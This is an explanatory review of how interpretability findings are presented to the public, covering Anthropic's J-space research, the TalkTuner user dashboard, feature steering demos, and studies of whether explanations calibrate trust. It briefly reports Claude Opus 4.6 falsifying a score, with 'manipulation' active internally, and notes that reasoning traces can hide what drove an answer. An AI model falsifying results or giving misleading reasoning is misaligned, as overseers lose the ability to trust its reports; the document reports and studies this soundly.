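In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel calls the J-space an "unfalsifiable tracker of consciousness". He expects the paper will never go through peer review and complains that research is becoming hard to distinguish from press releases. He objects similarly to Anthropic's earlier work on introspection. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers planted concepts in a model's activations and tested whether the model could report them. They claimed only a "limited, functional form of introspective awareness", but the title omits this qualification. Hoel argues that other interpretations fit the data better.

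His charge of unfalsifiability would be serious if Gurnee and colleagues had used the J-space to decide whether Claude has experiences, but they take no position on that. Their claims are about which information the model can report and reason with, and these could have failed if Claude had kept answering "8" after the swap.

Anthropic published outside commentary on its research in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory of the brain, asked whether concepts enter the J-space all at once, as they do in human conscious perception. Anthropic then ran new analyses and found that ambiguous evidence quickly settled into one interpretation. Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, reproduced some of the findings on an open model.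 This is better than no review, but Anthropic chose the commentators, and Dehaene and Naccache have an interest in their theory's success. Dehaene also acknowledges using Claude to help with the first draft.

In a more precise criticism in the same collection, Patrick Butlin and three co-authors say there is strong evidence that some of Claude's representations are available for reporting and reasoning. They are less sure that these representations form a single, unified system, which they expect many readers to assume.

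In the newspaper column *Inside AI's mind*, Au tells readers that Claude has "a small thinking room inside it". The J-space consists of directions in the same activations that carry everything else, so it is not a separate room. Au also says the room holds 20 to 30 ideas. The researchers found about 25 active words at a time, but many overlap in meaning, and Dehaene and Naccache put the number of distinct ideas at around six. The blogger thezvi gives both figures in *No Space Like J-Space*.

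### Scans, microscopes, thoughts and emotions

Anthropic often writes that a word "lights up" in Claude, which makes the J-lens sound like a brain scan. The comparison correctly suggests that researchers are recording activity during a task, and that activity alone doesn't establish what caused the answer. But brain scans measure neurons indirectly, whereas researchers can read every number in a model exactly and change any of them. Dehaene and Naccache describe swapping one concept for another as a dream for neuroscientists. The uncertainty in interpretability comes mostly from working out what the numbers mean. Calling the method a scan also encourages readers to trust it as they would a hospital test, though it hasn't been shown to be as reliable.

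Anthropic has also called its methods an "AI microscope", which conveys that models have real internal structure and that better tools reveal more of it. Unlike a microscope, though, the J-lens has a form of output that was decided in advance. It always returns a ranked list of words, even in roughly the first third of the model, where Gurnee and colleagues found the lists largely uninterpretable. It also misses concepts that need more than one token. Anthropic suggests in its summary that Claude's workspace consists almost entirely of words because words are all Claude can produce. That may be true, but the J-lens can only return words, so it would have given the same impression either way.

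"Thoughts" is a fairly good word for what the spider experiment found, because Claude used an unstated intermediate step to reach its answer. But people take a thought to be a complete statement that belongs to somebody. The J-lens produces separate words, so "hidden inner monologue" is misleading. If "blackmail" appears while Claude reads an email, Claude could be considering blackmail, recognising it as the topic or rejecting it. Anthropic treats "manipulation", which appeared while Claude Opus 4.6 was falsifying a score, as a sign of the model's intentions. This interpretation is plausible given what the model was doing, but the word alone wouldn't establish it.

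A more careful way to say "Claude was thinking of a spider" is "Claude's activations contained a pattern that usually makes it more likely to say 'spider', and replacing the pattern changed its answer." This is longer, but a non-expert can follow it.

Emotional language carries the greatest risk of misunderstanding. Gurnee and colleagues describe "panic" in the J-space as an emotional reaction, and they found "damn" there after Claude had failed to suppress a thought. Such words can be useful warnings, since a state linked to panic may affect what a model does next, but they don't show that the model feels anything. *J-Space*, an explainer on Hugging Face, similarly says that the paper as a whole neither demonstrates subjective experience nor rules it out.

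When Anthropic researchers suppressed the J-space while Claude described what it was like to be itself, its answers became flatter and more mechanical. The same thing happened when Claude described another person's experience in an imagined scene, so the J-space seems to support writing about experience in general. Readers who saw only the first result could easily take it as evidence that the researchers had switched off Claude's feelings.

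## Showing and changing a chatbot's internal state during a conversation

The findings about Claude came from conversations that Anthropic's researchers had set up. A display in the chat window could show people the chatbot's internal state during their own conversations, while they can still react to it. Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) argued in *The System Model and the User Model* that chatbots need such a display because people use machines more safely when they know what is happening inside them, as with fuel gauges in cars and thermometers in ovens.

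### What a chatbot's instruments would show

The idea began when Fernanda Viégas, a computer scientist at Harvard and a native Portuguese speaker, asked ChatGPT in Portuguese what to wear to a work event. Weaver (2025) recounts in *Inside the Black Box* that the chatbot recommended a suit and addressed her in masculine forms, then switched to feminine forms when she suggested a dress. Portuguese grammar revealed an inference about her gender that would not have been visible in English. Viégas and her colleague Martin Wattenberg suspected that the chatbot made such inferences in every language, and about more than gender.

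"The System Model and the User Model: Exploring AI Dashboard Design" calls a network's representation of the person it is talking to the User Model, and its representation of itself the System Model. A System Model display might show whether the chatbot is writing fiction or fact. A User Model display might include a warning light that turns on when the chatbot is judging the user negatively, as Microsoft's Bing chatbot seemed to do when it told someone, "You have not been a good user."

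Viégas and Wattenberg would show users even unreliable readings of a chatbot's internal state. They find a similar display in Teslas useful. The screen draws the traffic around the car, and sometimes the drawn cars jump between lanes while the real ones wait at a light, which reminds the driver that the system makes mistakes. But a driver can check the screen by looking out of the window, and chatbot users can check an estimate of their age, whereas they have nothing to check a "deception" reading against.

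The proposal was speculative. Viégas and Wattenberg had run no user studies and had no specific evidence that any large chatbot contained either model.

### How TalkTuner estimates who is typing

Chen, Wu and colleagues built the first full prototype, TalkTuner, with Viégas and Wattenberg as advisers (*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, 2024). It runs on LLaMa2Chat-13B, an openly available model from Meta, and shows estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status beside the chat.

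The team needed labelled conversations to train its probes and found no suitable set of real ones, so it used GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat to generate 13,900, with instructions such as making sure the conversation reflected the user's gender. GPT-4 then inferred the users' characteristics from the text. Its answers matched the intended labels 88% of the time for age, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status, but it usually couldn't determine education unless the text stated it. The team dropped a non-binary category because the generated conversations and the resulting probes conflated gender identity with sexual orientation.

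GPT-4's agreement shows that the conversations contain cues a language model can detect, but real women, teenagers or poor people may not give those cues when they talk. For example, if the invented women keep asking about dresses, a probe will learn to treat mentions of dresses as a sign that the user is a woman.

To take a reading, the software adds an unfinished sentence after the user's last message, such as "I think the gender of this user is", and records the model's activation at the final token. A probe for one category, such as "female", then calculates

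*p* = σ(⟨*x*, θ⟩)

Here *x* is the activation, a list of 5,120 numbers, and θ is an equally long list of weights the probe learned in training. The angle brackets mean that the program multiplies each number by its weight and adds the products. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns the total into a value between 0 and 1. For an invented activation with only three numbers, *x* = (2, −1, 0.5), and weights θ = (0.8, 0.3, −0.4), the total is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 1.1. Since σ(1.1) is about 0.75, the display would show "female, 75%".

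That percentage is the probe's confidence, although it looks like the chatbot's. The extra sentence also prompts the model to classify the user, so the reading may reflect an estimate the model would not have used when answering a question about exercise, for example.

Asking the chatbot directly works much less well. When the researchers asked it to name the user's gender, it declined to guess in 88% of conversations. In one of these conversations, the logit lens showed the correct answer in the middle layers, replaced by a refusal in the last two. This is a good argument for instruments, since the model's activations contained information that was missing from its answer.

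### Correcting the estimate

TalkTuner users can also "pin" a characteristic, for example by telling the system to treat them as male. The software then steers the model by replacing the activation *x* with

*x* + *Nv*

where *v* is a direction associated with the chosen category and *N* sets the strength. In the three-number example, suppose the direction for "male" is *v* = (−0.6, 0, 0.8) and *N* is 2. The new activation is (0.8, −1, 2.1). The probe's total falls to 0.64 − 0.3 − 0.84 = −0.5, and its estimate for "female" drops from 75% to about 38%.

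The directions come from a second set of probes, called control probes, which Chen and colleagues trained on activations at the end of the user's message, without the added sentence. In their tests, they applied the directions at a strength of 8 in ten of the model's layers while it wrote its reply.

For each characteristic, the team wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style hair for a formal event. The model answered each question twice, under opposite settings, and GPT-4 judged which answer suited which kind of user, a task where guessing would succeed half the time.

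| | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading accuracy, reading probes | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| Reading accuracy, control probes | 96% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| Successful steering, reading probes | 90% | 80% | 87% | 93% |
| Successful steering, control probes | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |

The team measured reading accuracy on invented conversations that it had kept out of training. The steering results are stronger evidence that the model uses these directions. But the probes that are most accurate for reading are the least effective for steering, so the dashboard uses one set of directions for its display and another for its controls.

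Steering sometimes changed more than the model's tone. When a user in Los Angeles asked how to get to Hawaii, the model suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the model's estimate of the user's socioeconomic status to low, it answered that no direct flights were available. A user who received only the second answer would have no reason to suspect that it depended on an estimate of their status.

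With education set to "some schooling", the model used emojis in its explanation of molecular biology, described DNA as a special book of instructions, and wrongly called a protein a new copy of the cell. The college version was drier but gave the correct sequence from DNA to RNA to protein.

These examples show what the model can do when researchers set its estimate of the user, but not how often it misinforms users it classifies as poor or uneducated when researchers don't intervene.

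### Nineteen participants, mostly from science and technology

Chen and colleagues then watched 19 people use TalkTuner to get advice on a party outfit, a holiday and an exercise plan. All had used chatbots before, most came from science or technology, 16 were students or researchers, and nine had doctorates. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this group is a poor guide to how the general public would react.

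Participants used a plain chatbot, one with the display, and one with both the display and controls (the full dashboard). They were significantly more willing to use the full dashboard again than the plain chatbot. They rated their wish to see the chatbot's estimates at 6.1 out of 7 and their wish to use the controls at 6.0. The researchers shuffled the order of the tasks but apparently not of the interfaces, so participants probably used the full dashboard last, when they had already had some practice and the controls were new to them.

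Nearly half the participants found biased answers by changing the settings. One asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, set his socioeconomic status towards "low", and got an eight-day trip. Three people received longer or more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. One of them would presumably never have made this comparison in an ordinary chat window, since seeing the difference requires two versions of the same answer. The controls seem to have been more useful than the display for finding bias.

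People sometimes wanted the chatbot to take their characteristics into account. The system misclassified one man as a woman and kept suggesting dresses, but he would have been happy with stereotypical advice for men.

The display was wrong about him, but it seems to have been right about the model, which was treating him as a woman. A display is most useful in this situation because it explains the bad advice and gives the user something to correct. If a probe misreads the model, the user may correct an estimate that had no effect on the answer. The study measured only how well the display matched the participants, not how well it matched the model.

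By that measure, the display was right 78% of the time for age, gender and education after six exchanges. All 19 participants had degrees and probably all were between 18 and 64, so a display that always showed "adult, college, female" would have done better, at about 86%.

Across all exchanges, accuracy was 70% for men and 59% for women. One woman wrote that she didn't own any dresses, and the system classified her as a man with some schooling. It reclassified another woman as a man after she mentioned that she enjoyed outdoor activities. Chen and colleagues warn that the sample is too small to establish a gap, but these mistakes are what one would expect from probes trained on stereotyped conversations. Gender can be easier to identify from real text. When the team gave the model five comments from each of 3,044 Reddit users, the reading probe identified the writer's gender with 85% accuracy,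 averaged over men and women.

### Golden Gate Claude and its successors

For 24 hours in May 2024, a month before the TalkTuner paper, Anthropic let visitors to its website chat with a version of Claude 3 Sonnet in which researchers had turned up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Visitors saw no display of the model's internal state. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model would recommend spending $10 on driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Its love stories featured a car that longed to cross the bridge, and it was likely to say that it looked like the bridge. Willison, in *Golden Gate Claude*, called the model "absurdly fun and weird". When he asked it to name a pet pelican, its first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

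Visitors could learn that researchers had found a part of the model that corresponded to a recognisable concept, and that turning it up affected answers on unrelated subjects. The exaggeration helped because, in a single conversation, nobody would have noticed Claude mentioning bridges 2% more often.

But visitors couldn't tell from the conversation how Anthropic had produced the effect, because a hidden instruction to bring up the bridge at every opportunity would have led to similar replies. They had to rely on Anthropic's statement that it had used no such instruction and had made "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations. That statement fits the company's published research.

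The demonstration also didn't show how carefully researchers have to choose a feature and a strength. Anthropic had found millions of features and picked one with a clear label and a funny effect. Visitors couldn't reduce its strength or compare it with a less successful feature. Anthropic later studied whether steering could reduce social biases in *Evaluating feature steering* (2024). *Appendix to Evaluating Feature Steering* reports that, for 29 features, steering had no significant effect on accuracy on a test of medical questions within a "sweet spot" of strengths between −5 and 5. Stronger steering can make a model worse at other tasks, which visitors wouldn't have guessed from seeing only a harmless obsession with a bridge.

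*The Eiffel Tower Llama* repeats the demonstration with an openly available model and a different landmark, and describes more of the difficulties. The best steering strength was about half the typical size of a layer's activations. The range of usable strengths was so narrow that it was hard to find one that worked across prompts. Holding the feature at a fixed value worked better than adding a fixed amount to it, and steering several Eiffel Tower features together was barely better than steering one.

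Neuronpedia gives visitors much more control. Neuronpedia's *Steering* describes a page where they choose a model, then pick a preset or search for features by their written explanations. A slider sets the strength of each feature, and a negative value removes the feature instead of adding it. Visitors can try weak, strong and negative settings and see when the text starts to become incoherent. They still depend on the labels, though. Someone who turns up a feature labelled "honesty" and sees no change can't tell whether the strength is too low or the label is wrong.

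Lin also says he experimented with "Safety Dashboards", which he built by making a few changes to the steering page. One was a prototype for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and he thought it could easily be extended to topics such as deception. The company Goodfire also offered a public steering interface, but it announced in February 2026, in a notice on its *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*, that it had deprecated the interface, so people who want to learn from these tools can't count on them remaining available.

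### Sliders and personality charts

Later studies tested whether people without specialist training could use steering or displays for everyday purposes. Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Chatbots*, gave 14 people three steered chatbots and an ordinary one for tasks such as choosing gifts and restaurants. The first steered chatbot had a slider, which for gifts ran from "budget" at −100 to "luxury" at 100. The second set the steering strength beforehand from people's choices between pairs of sample answers. The third adjusted the strength during the conversation based on people's reactions and displayed the result (for example, "40% budget").

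Participants didn't rate the steered chatbots significantly higher than the ordinary one for satisfaction, feeling of control or willingness to use them again, though they expected the steered ones to remember their preferences better. All 14 participants chose a steered version as their favourite, which would happen only about 2% of the time if they had picked among the four chatbots at random. Six preferred the slider, five the automatic version and three the one with sample answers. Some wanted to control the steering themselves, while others wanted the chatbot to infer their preferences. Bo and colleagues also found that people were significantly more satisfied with their favourite than with the ordinary chatbot, but this comparison favours steering because it sets the best of three versions against a single alternative.

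An accurate display can still mislead people about what it measures. "40% budget" is the setting the software is applying, so it can't be wrong about the model in the way a probe can, but it can be wrong about the person. One participant felt judged when the chatbot attributed a preference to them that they hadn't intended, and two others wanted to edit what it had learned. The version with sample answers once settled on −75, strongly "budget", for someone who wanted luxury and then had to keep asking for more expensive gifts.

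In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) tested something closer to the System Model. They asked 80 US adults, recruited online, to design an emotional-support chatbot by writing its system prompt, the standing instructions that shape its behaviour. Before chatting with it, some participants saw a circular chart of its predicted personality, with traits such as empathy, toxicity and sycophancy (the tendency to flatter and agree). The others saw only definitions of the traits.

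To find the direction for a trait, the researchers subtracted the model's average activations in responses that lacked the trait from those in responses that showed it. If *a* is the activation at the end of a participant's system prompt and *b* is the trait's direction, the score is

*s* = (*a* · *b*) / ‖*b*‖

A trait's score measures how far the activation *a* lies along the trait's direction *b*. For example, if *a* = (3, 1) and *b* = (4, 3), the score is (12 + 3)/5 = 3. The software then rescales the scores so that people can compare traits on one chart.

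The chart was more reliable for some traits than others. Karny and colleagues had another model write system prompts that expressed each trait at five levels, then checked how well the scores followed those levels. The levels explained between 73% and 90% of the variation in scores for empathy, toxicity and three other traits, but only 56% or 57% for sycophancy and 34% for hallucination (inventing facts). Shorter prompts also produced more extreme scores even when the meaning was the same, so a user who only shortened their instructions might think they had changed the chatbot's personality.

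People who saw the chart trusted their chatbot more but didn't revise their instructions any more often. Participants' own predictions differed from the chart's scores on 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. Karny and colleagues conclude that people misjudge how their chatbots will behave. But the scores are also predictions, and some are weak, so part of the mismatch could come from errors in the scores. Comparing both sets of predictions with what the chatbots wrote would show which was more accurate.

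### Privacy and being classified

Five of the 19 TalkTuner participants said they were uncomfortable seeing the chatbot's estimates of them, and seven worried about privacy. Most of their objections were to the guessing itself, which a chatbot may do whether or not users can see the results. One woman, offended by the system's mistakes, still said of its estimates, "I'd rather see it and be able to adjust it."

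Correcting a mistake can also be unpleasant. A participant pointed out that a poor person might not enjoy having to set their own status to "low". Another thought the display could hurt a man whose friends already teased him for being feminine. Viégas and Wattenberg had expected problems like these. They suggested showing only what is true, necessary and kind, and gave the example of a coding assistant that estimates a programmer's skill. The three criteria can conflict, because an unflattering estimate may be the one that explains a bad answer. Some participants also asked for finer categories, including ethnicity and non-binary gender, which would make the display fairer to some users and more intrusive for others.

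Chen and colleagues see a privacy advantage in steering, because people don't have to type personal details into a conversation that a company may store. That advantage exists only if the company doesn't store the steering settings. A probe also turns a pattern among thousands of numbers into a plain label, such as "upper class, 90%", which is much easier to save, sell or leak. Viégas and Wattenberg proposed that chatbot providers pass such readings to other developers, so they could build their own displays. A shop that received the readings could use them to set prices. Weaver quotes the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain on a car dealer's chatbot that works out how much a customer is prepared to spend.

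Zittrain argues that people could ask or require companies to show what their models infer about users and to let users correct it. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) reproduces two privacy controls that ChatGPT users already have, a switch for its memory and another to keep conversations out of training. These controls limit what the company does with a conversation but don't show what the model has inferred from it. The examples of displays and controls in Viégas and Wattenberg's *Dashboards for AI* (2025) come from Goodfire, the nonprofit Transluce and their own laboratory, not from the companies behind the best-known chatbots.

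Those companies would have to build the displays themselves or open their models to others, because outsiders can't read the activations of a closed model. Computing costs are unlikely to be the main obstacle, since Chen and colleagues trained each TalkTuner probe in about three minutes on a single graphics processor. A bigger obstacle may be that companies don't want customers to see an estimate of their social class next to an answer that the estimate influenced.

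## Whether seeing inside a model makes trust more accurate

People can check a chatbot's estimate of their age or gender, but usually not its answer to a question about tax law. Many supporters of transparency hope that seeing how a model reached an answer will help people decide whether to believe it. Researchers were testing this years before chatbots became popular, mostly by showing people explanations rather than a model's internal states.

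### Counting right and wrong answers separately

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) follows research on how people work with machines in distinguishing trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a choice. A student can distrust a chatbot and still copy its answer to meet a deadline. To find out whether people rely on a chatbot correctly, researchers also need to know which of its answers were right.

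People's stated trust in a model doesn't always change along with their reliance on it. The interface in *PaperTrail* (2026) links each claim in a model's answer to the evidence for it. The 26 participants said they trusted the model less with this interface than with an ordinary one, but their reliance on the model did not change significantly.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A user accepts or rejects each answer, first without a display of the model's internal state and then with one. (The numbers are invented.)

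| | Without display | With display |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 80 | 72 | 78 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 20 | 10 | 17 |
| All answers accepted | 82 | 95 |
| Correct decisions | 82 | 81 |

A decision is correct if the user accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one. Without the display, the user makes 72 + 10 = 82 correct decisions. With it, the user makes 78 + 3 = 81, one more than they would make by accepting every answer. A researcher who counted only acceptances would report a large gain in trust.

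The user now rejects fewer right answers (under-reliance), two instead of eight, but accepts more wrong ones (over-reliance), 17 instead of ten. If the questions were about drug doses, the harm from accepting seven more wrong answers could far outweigh the benefit of rejecting six fewer right ones.

### Apartments with too many bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with a total of 3,800 laypeople recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model, which added up a fixed amount for each bathroom, each square foot and so on. Some participants saw these amounts, while others saw only the predicted price. The model used either two characteristics or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so any difference in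 behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

People who saw the workings of the two-characteristic model understood it well enough to guess its predictions more accurately than any other group. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-characteristic model without seeing its workings. On ordinary apartments, most people would have done better to accept the model's predictions.

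The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model badly overvalued because it added $350,000 per bathroom. People who could see that figure corrected the price less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American median, gave the same result.

Interpretability tools can mislead specialists too. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 about two tools that show how much each input contributes to a prediction. Lincroft and colleagues summarise the result as over-trust, with practitioners applying the tools' output beyond what the methods support. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) reports a controlled experiment with 119 machine-learning practitioners. With access to interpretability tools, participants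 spent about a fifth as long on the task and were 17% less accurate about the data and the model.

Other tools highlight the parts of a text or picture that supposedly mattered most to the model's answer. Lincroft and colleagues cite work by Schuff and colleagues in which ordinary users read highlights as causes, even where the model didn't rely on the highlighted part. If a program labels a photograph "wolf" and the tool highlights the ears, most people would conclude that the program relied on the ears. If the program still answers "wolf" when somebody covers the ears, they were wrong, but they couldn't have known that from the highlights. Some highlighting methods produce similar pictures whether or not the model has learned anything.

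### Showing people a model's written reasoning

Many chatbots now write out intermediate steps before they answer, and users can often read this text, which researchers call a reasoning trace, or a summary of it. The trace reads like an account of how the model reached its answer, but it can omit what determined the answer, so it isn't a reliable view of the computation.

In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), 752 people recruited online played hiring managers. For each of 40 invented candidates, they decided whether to hire, saw an AI recommendation, and decided again. For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI both had the candidate's education and experience. For the last 20, participants also had a rating for personality fit, and the researchers told them that the AI didn't have it. Some participants saw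 only the recommendation, while others also saw brief or extensive reasoning.

When people had the extra rating, they agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time if they saw no reasoning, 81.3% if they saw brief reasoning, and 81.7% if they saw extensive reasoning. The researchers designed the task so that people with the rating could be more accurate than the AI, which means the additional agreement was probably a mistake.

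Chen, Gao and Liang's evidence that seeing the AI's reasoning made decisions worse is less direct. Accuracy rose by 18.2 percentage points from the first half to the second for people who saw no reasoning, but by only 16.2 points for those who saw brief reasoning and 15.0 for those who saw extensive reasoning. They conclude that the reasoning led people to use less of their own knowledge. But it also modestly improved accuracy in the first half, when people were right to rely on the AI, so the smaller gains may partly reflect a higher starting point.

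In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) used questions that participants could follow but mostly couldn't solve. They recruited high-school graduates online and assigned 25 to each format. Each person judged a language model's answers to eight problems in mathematics, physics or chemistry from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were correct.

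| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw traces accepted many more right answers than people who saw nothing, and almost exactly as many wrong ones. That is an improvement, so the figures don't support the study's conclusion that traces persuade people to accept answers regardless of whether they are correct. The conclusion better fits the one-sided argument, which raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers.

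The two-sided format looks best for catching errors, but the 7-point difference in wrong answers accepted could easily be chance. By a rough calculation, the margin of error is about 14 points either way, and the main text reports no significance tests. The ranking also depends on the model being wrong half the time. If the model were right 80% of the time and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the study, about 69% of their decisions would be correct with traces, 68% with one-sided arguments and 65% with two-sided ones, compared with 80% if they accepted every answer.

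People also have trouble seeing what is missing from a model's reasoning. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 online workers a moral judgement, with an image and a model's reasoning about it, and asked whether the reasoning contained an error. The researchers had planted errors in most of the explanations. Workers reported an error in 69% of explanations that contradicted themselves and 66% of those with invented details, but in only 39% of those that left out an important step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound explanations. Omissions were the most common fault the researchers found in reasoning that models had produced unaided.

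Workers who agreed with a judgement tended to trust the model more and to report fewer errors. Park and colleagues read this as evidence that people trust a model because they like its conclusion. The cause could also run the other way, because someone who spots a contradiction has good reason to reject the conclusion. Average trust fell from 3.2 to 2.3 out of 7 when the reasoning contradicted itself, so workers paid at least some attention to the reasoning.

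### Why an explanation can make people less careful

People can take an explanation as a sign of competence regardless of its content. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) had people recruited online ask a chatbot about a bad habit or a difficult feeling. In one version, the chatbot first displayed "thinking" for five seconds, such as a statement that it aimed to give expert guidance based on evidence. The researchers generated the advice in the same way for every version. People found the chatbot with the expert-sounding thinking competent and trustworthy, although it had only claimed expertise. Park and colleagues found that confident wording made workers less likely to notice errors, without clearly changing how much they agreed with the model or trusted it.

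Explanations may also create the illusion of understanding that Cho and colleagues suspected in people who watched video lessons. One participant in *ReTrace* (2025), which presents reasoning traces as diagrams, said that confidence "comes from understanding how it got this result." Such confidence is sensible only if the person has understood correctly. In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), people with little experience of data visualisation trusted ChatGPT's charts because they looked clear, even when the design was flawed, and rarely checked them. In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who found a trace helpful judged 87% of the answers to be correct, and 56% of their judgements were right. Those who found it unhelpful judged 36% of the answers to be correct, and 67% of their judgements were right. The traces people found unhelpful may have accompanied more wrong answers, but finding a trace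 helpful clearly did not show whether its answer was right.

A third possible reason is that checking takes effort. An explanation saves work only if checking it is easier than solving the problem. Otherwise, people may skip the check and be satisfied that someone could do it. Practitioners spent little time on the task in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, which fits this account, and Kaur and colleagues attribute their result to limits on people's time and attention.

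Laziness can't fully explain the problem, though, because paying people to be accurate doesn't solve it. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment with a model that was usually wrong. People answered 27% of the questions correctly without the model and 9% with it. Paying them for accuracy raised the 9% only to 16%. In the apartment experiments, the problem seems to have been information overload. People looking at a table of prices per bathroom may not have noticed that the apartment had more bathrooms than bedrooms.

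### Remedies

One group of remedies, called cognitive forcing, makes people think before they can accept an answer, for example by asking for their own answer first. According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, these methods can reduce over-reliance but demand more effort, which users may not tolerate for long.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found some support for asking people to make their own estimates before showing them a model. In their third experiment, people estimated every apartment price before they learned that there was a model. Those who then saw how the model worked corrected its mistakes better than people had in the earlier experiments. But the researchers had also shortened the training and stopped putting the unusual apartments last, so the improvement may have had other causes.

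In the hiring experiment, all participants made their own decision before seeing the AI's, and showing the AI's reasoning still increased agreement with the AI. So asking people to decide first doesn't remove the effect. The experiment couldn't test whether it reduces the effect, because there was no comparison group that skipped this step.

Placing a warning beside the result worked better. In the fourth apartment experiment, some people saw a note saying that an apartment's layout was unusual. With the note, seeing the model's workings no longer made people noticeably worse at correcting its mistake. The note was easy to write because the researchers knew which apartments were odd. To give similar warnings, a chatbot would need a way to recognise questions it is likely to get wrong.

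PatchLens puts a caveat next to each display for the same reason, but nobody has compared it with a version that puts the caveats elsewhere. Lincroft and colleagues say the current version only partly meets their aim of stating each result's limits where people read the result. A general caveat such as "this method is approximate" may also be less effective than the apartment note, which identified exactly what people should look at.

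Sources seem more useful than explanations. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises research in which explanations made people trust both right and wrong suggestions more, while sources made them accept more of the right ones and fewer of the wrong ones. A source gives the reader something outside the model to check. But *Signals, Evidence, and Context* adds that citations can increase trust even when they only weakly support a claim, presumably because many people never open them.

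In an experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, cited by Palod and colleagues, confidence scores made users' trust better calibrated but didn't make their decisions more accurate. For example, if a model labels ten answers "70% confident" and seven are right, a user can trust the answers to the right degree overall and still not know which three to reject.

Teaching people about language models has had mixed results. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 Estonian high-school students eight mathematics puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. Nineteen students first read a text about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it, and the other 17 read only a general introduction.

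Students who read the full text accepted 49% of the wrong suggestions, compared with 56% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also rejected 37% of the right suggestions, compared with 19%, which was a statistically significant difference. If both kinds of error count equally, the students who read the text chose correctly about 57% of the time and the other group about 62%. Reading the text seems to have made students more suspicious of the suggestions without helping them tell right ones from wrong ones.

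The length of the lesson may explain why students did better after the two-hour workshop in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026). Puppart and Aru's students spent an average of 4.3 minutes reading. But length can't be the only factor, since Puppart and Aru also cite earlier experiments in which a short text reduced over-reliance.

General reminders to check may also help, but accounts of the evidence differ. Palod and colleagues write that the remedies Bo, Wan and Anderson tested in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) reduced over-reliance without improving appropriate reliance. Puppart and Aru write that one of those remedies, a reminder to verify the answer, reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. Both accounts could be true if the reminder worked better than the other remedies.

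Most of these experiments asked people to accept or reject an answer that was clearly right or wrong. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) points out that researchers have paid less attention to tasks such as writing, where people use AI to work faster and don't want interruptions. Someone drafting a letter would probably switch off a tool that made them write their own version of each sentence first.

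### What carries over to displays of internal states

Few of these experiments showed people anything from inside a language model. The closest evidence is from Karny and colleagues' test of personality charts, which increased people's trust in their chatbots but did not lead them to revise their instructions more often. Neither that study nor the TalkTuner study measured how many right and wrong answers people accepted.

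Some of the mechanisms probably carry over. A percentage beside a chat window looks technical, which makes the system seem competent, and people could read a word from the logit lens as a cause of the model's answer, just as they do with highlights. Dense displays may also distract people. In the apartment experiments, even a handful of numbers seems to have drawn people's attention away from an obvious oddity.

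A model's written reasoning usually supports the answer that follows it, though, while a reading of its internals can be evidence against that answer. A warning light that comes on when a model's activations resemble those behind its past mistakes would work more like the note about the strange apartment than like an explanation.

How much such a light helped would depend on how well it tracked errors, which users could not judge from its appearance. Suppose the model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and the light comes on for 15 of the 20 wrong answers and eight of the 80 right ones. A user who rejected every answer with a light would make 87 correct decisions, accepting 72 right answers and rejecting 15 wrong ones. If the light instead came on at random for a quarter of all answers, the same user would on average accept 60 right answers and reject five wrong ones. That makes 65 correct decisions,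 compared with 80 from accepting every answer.

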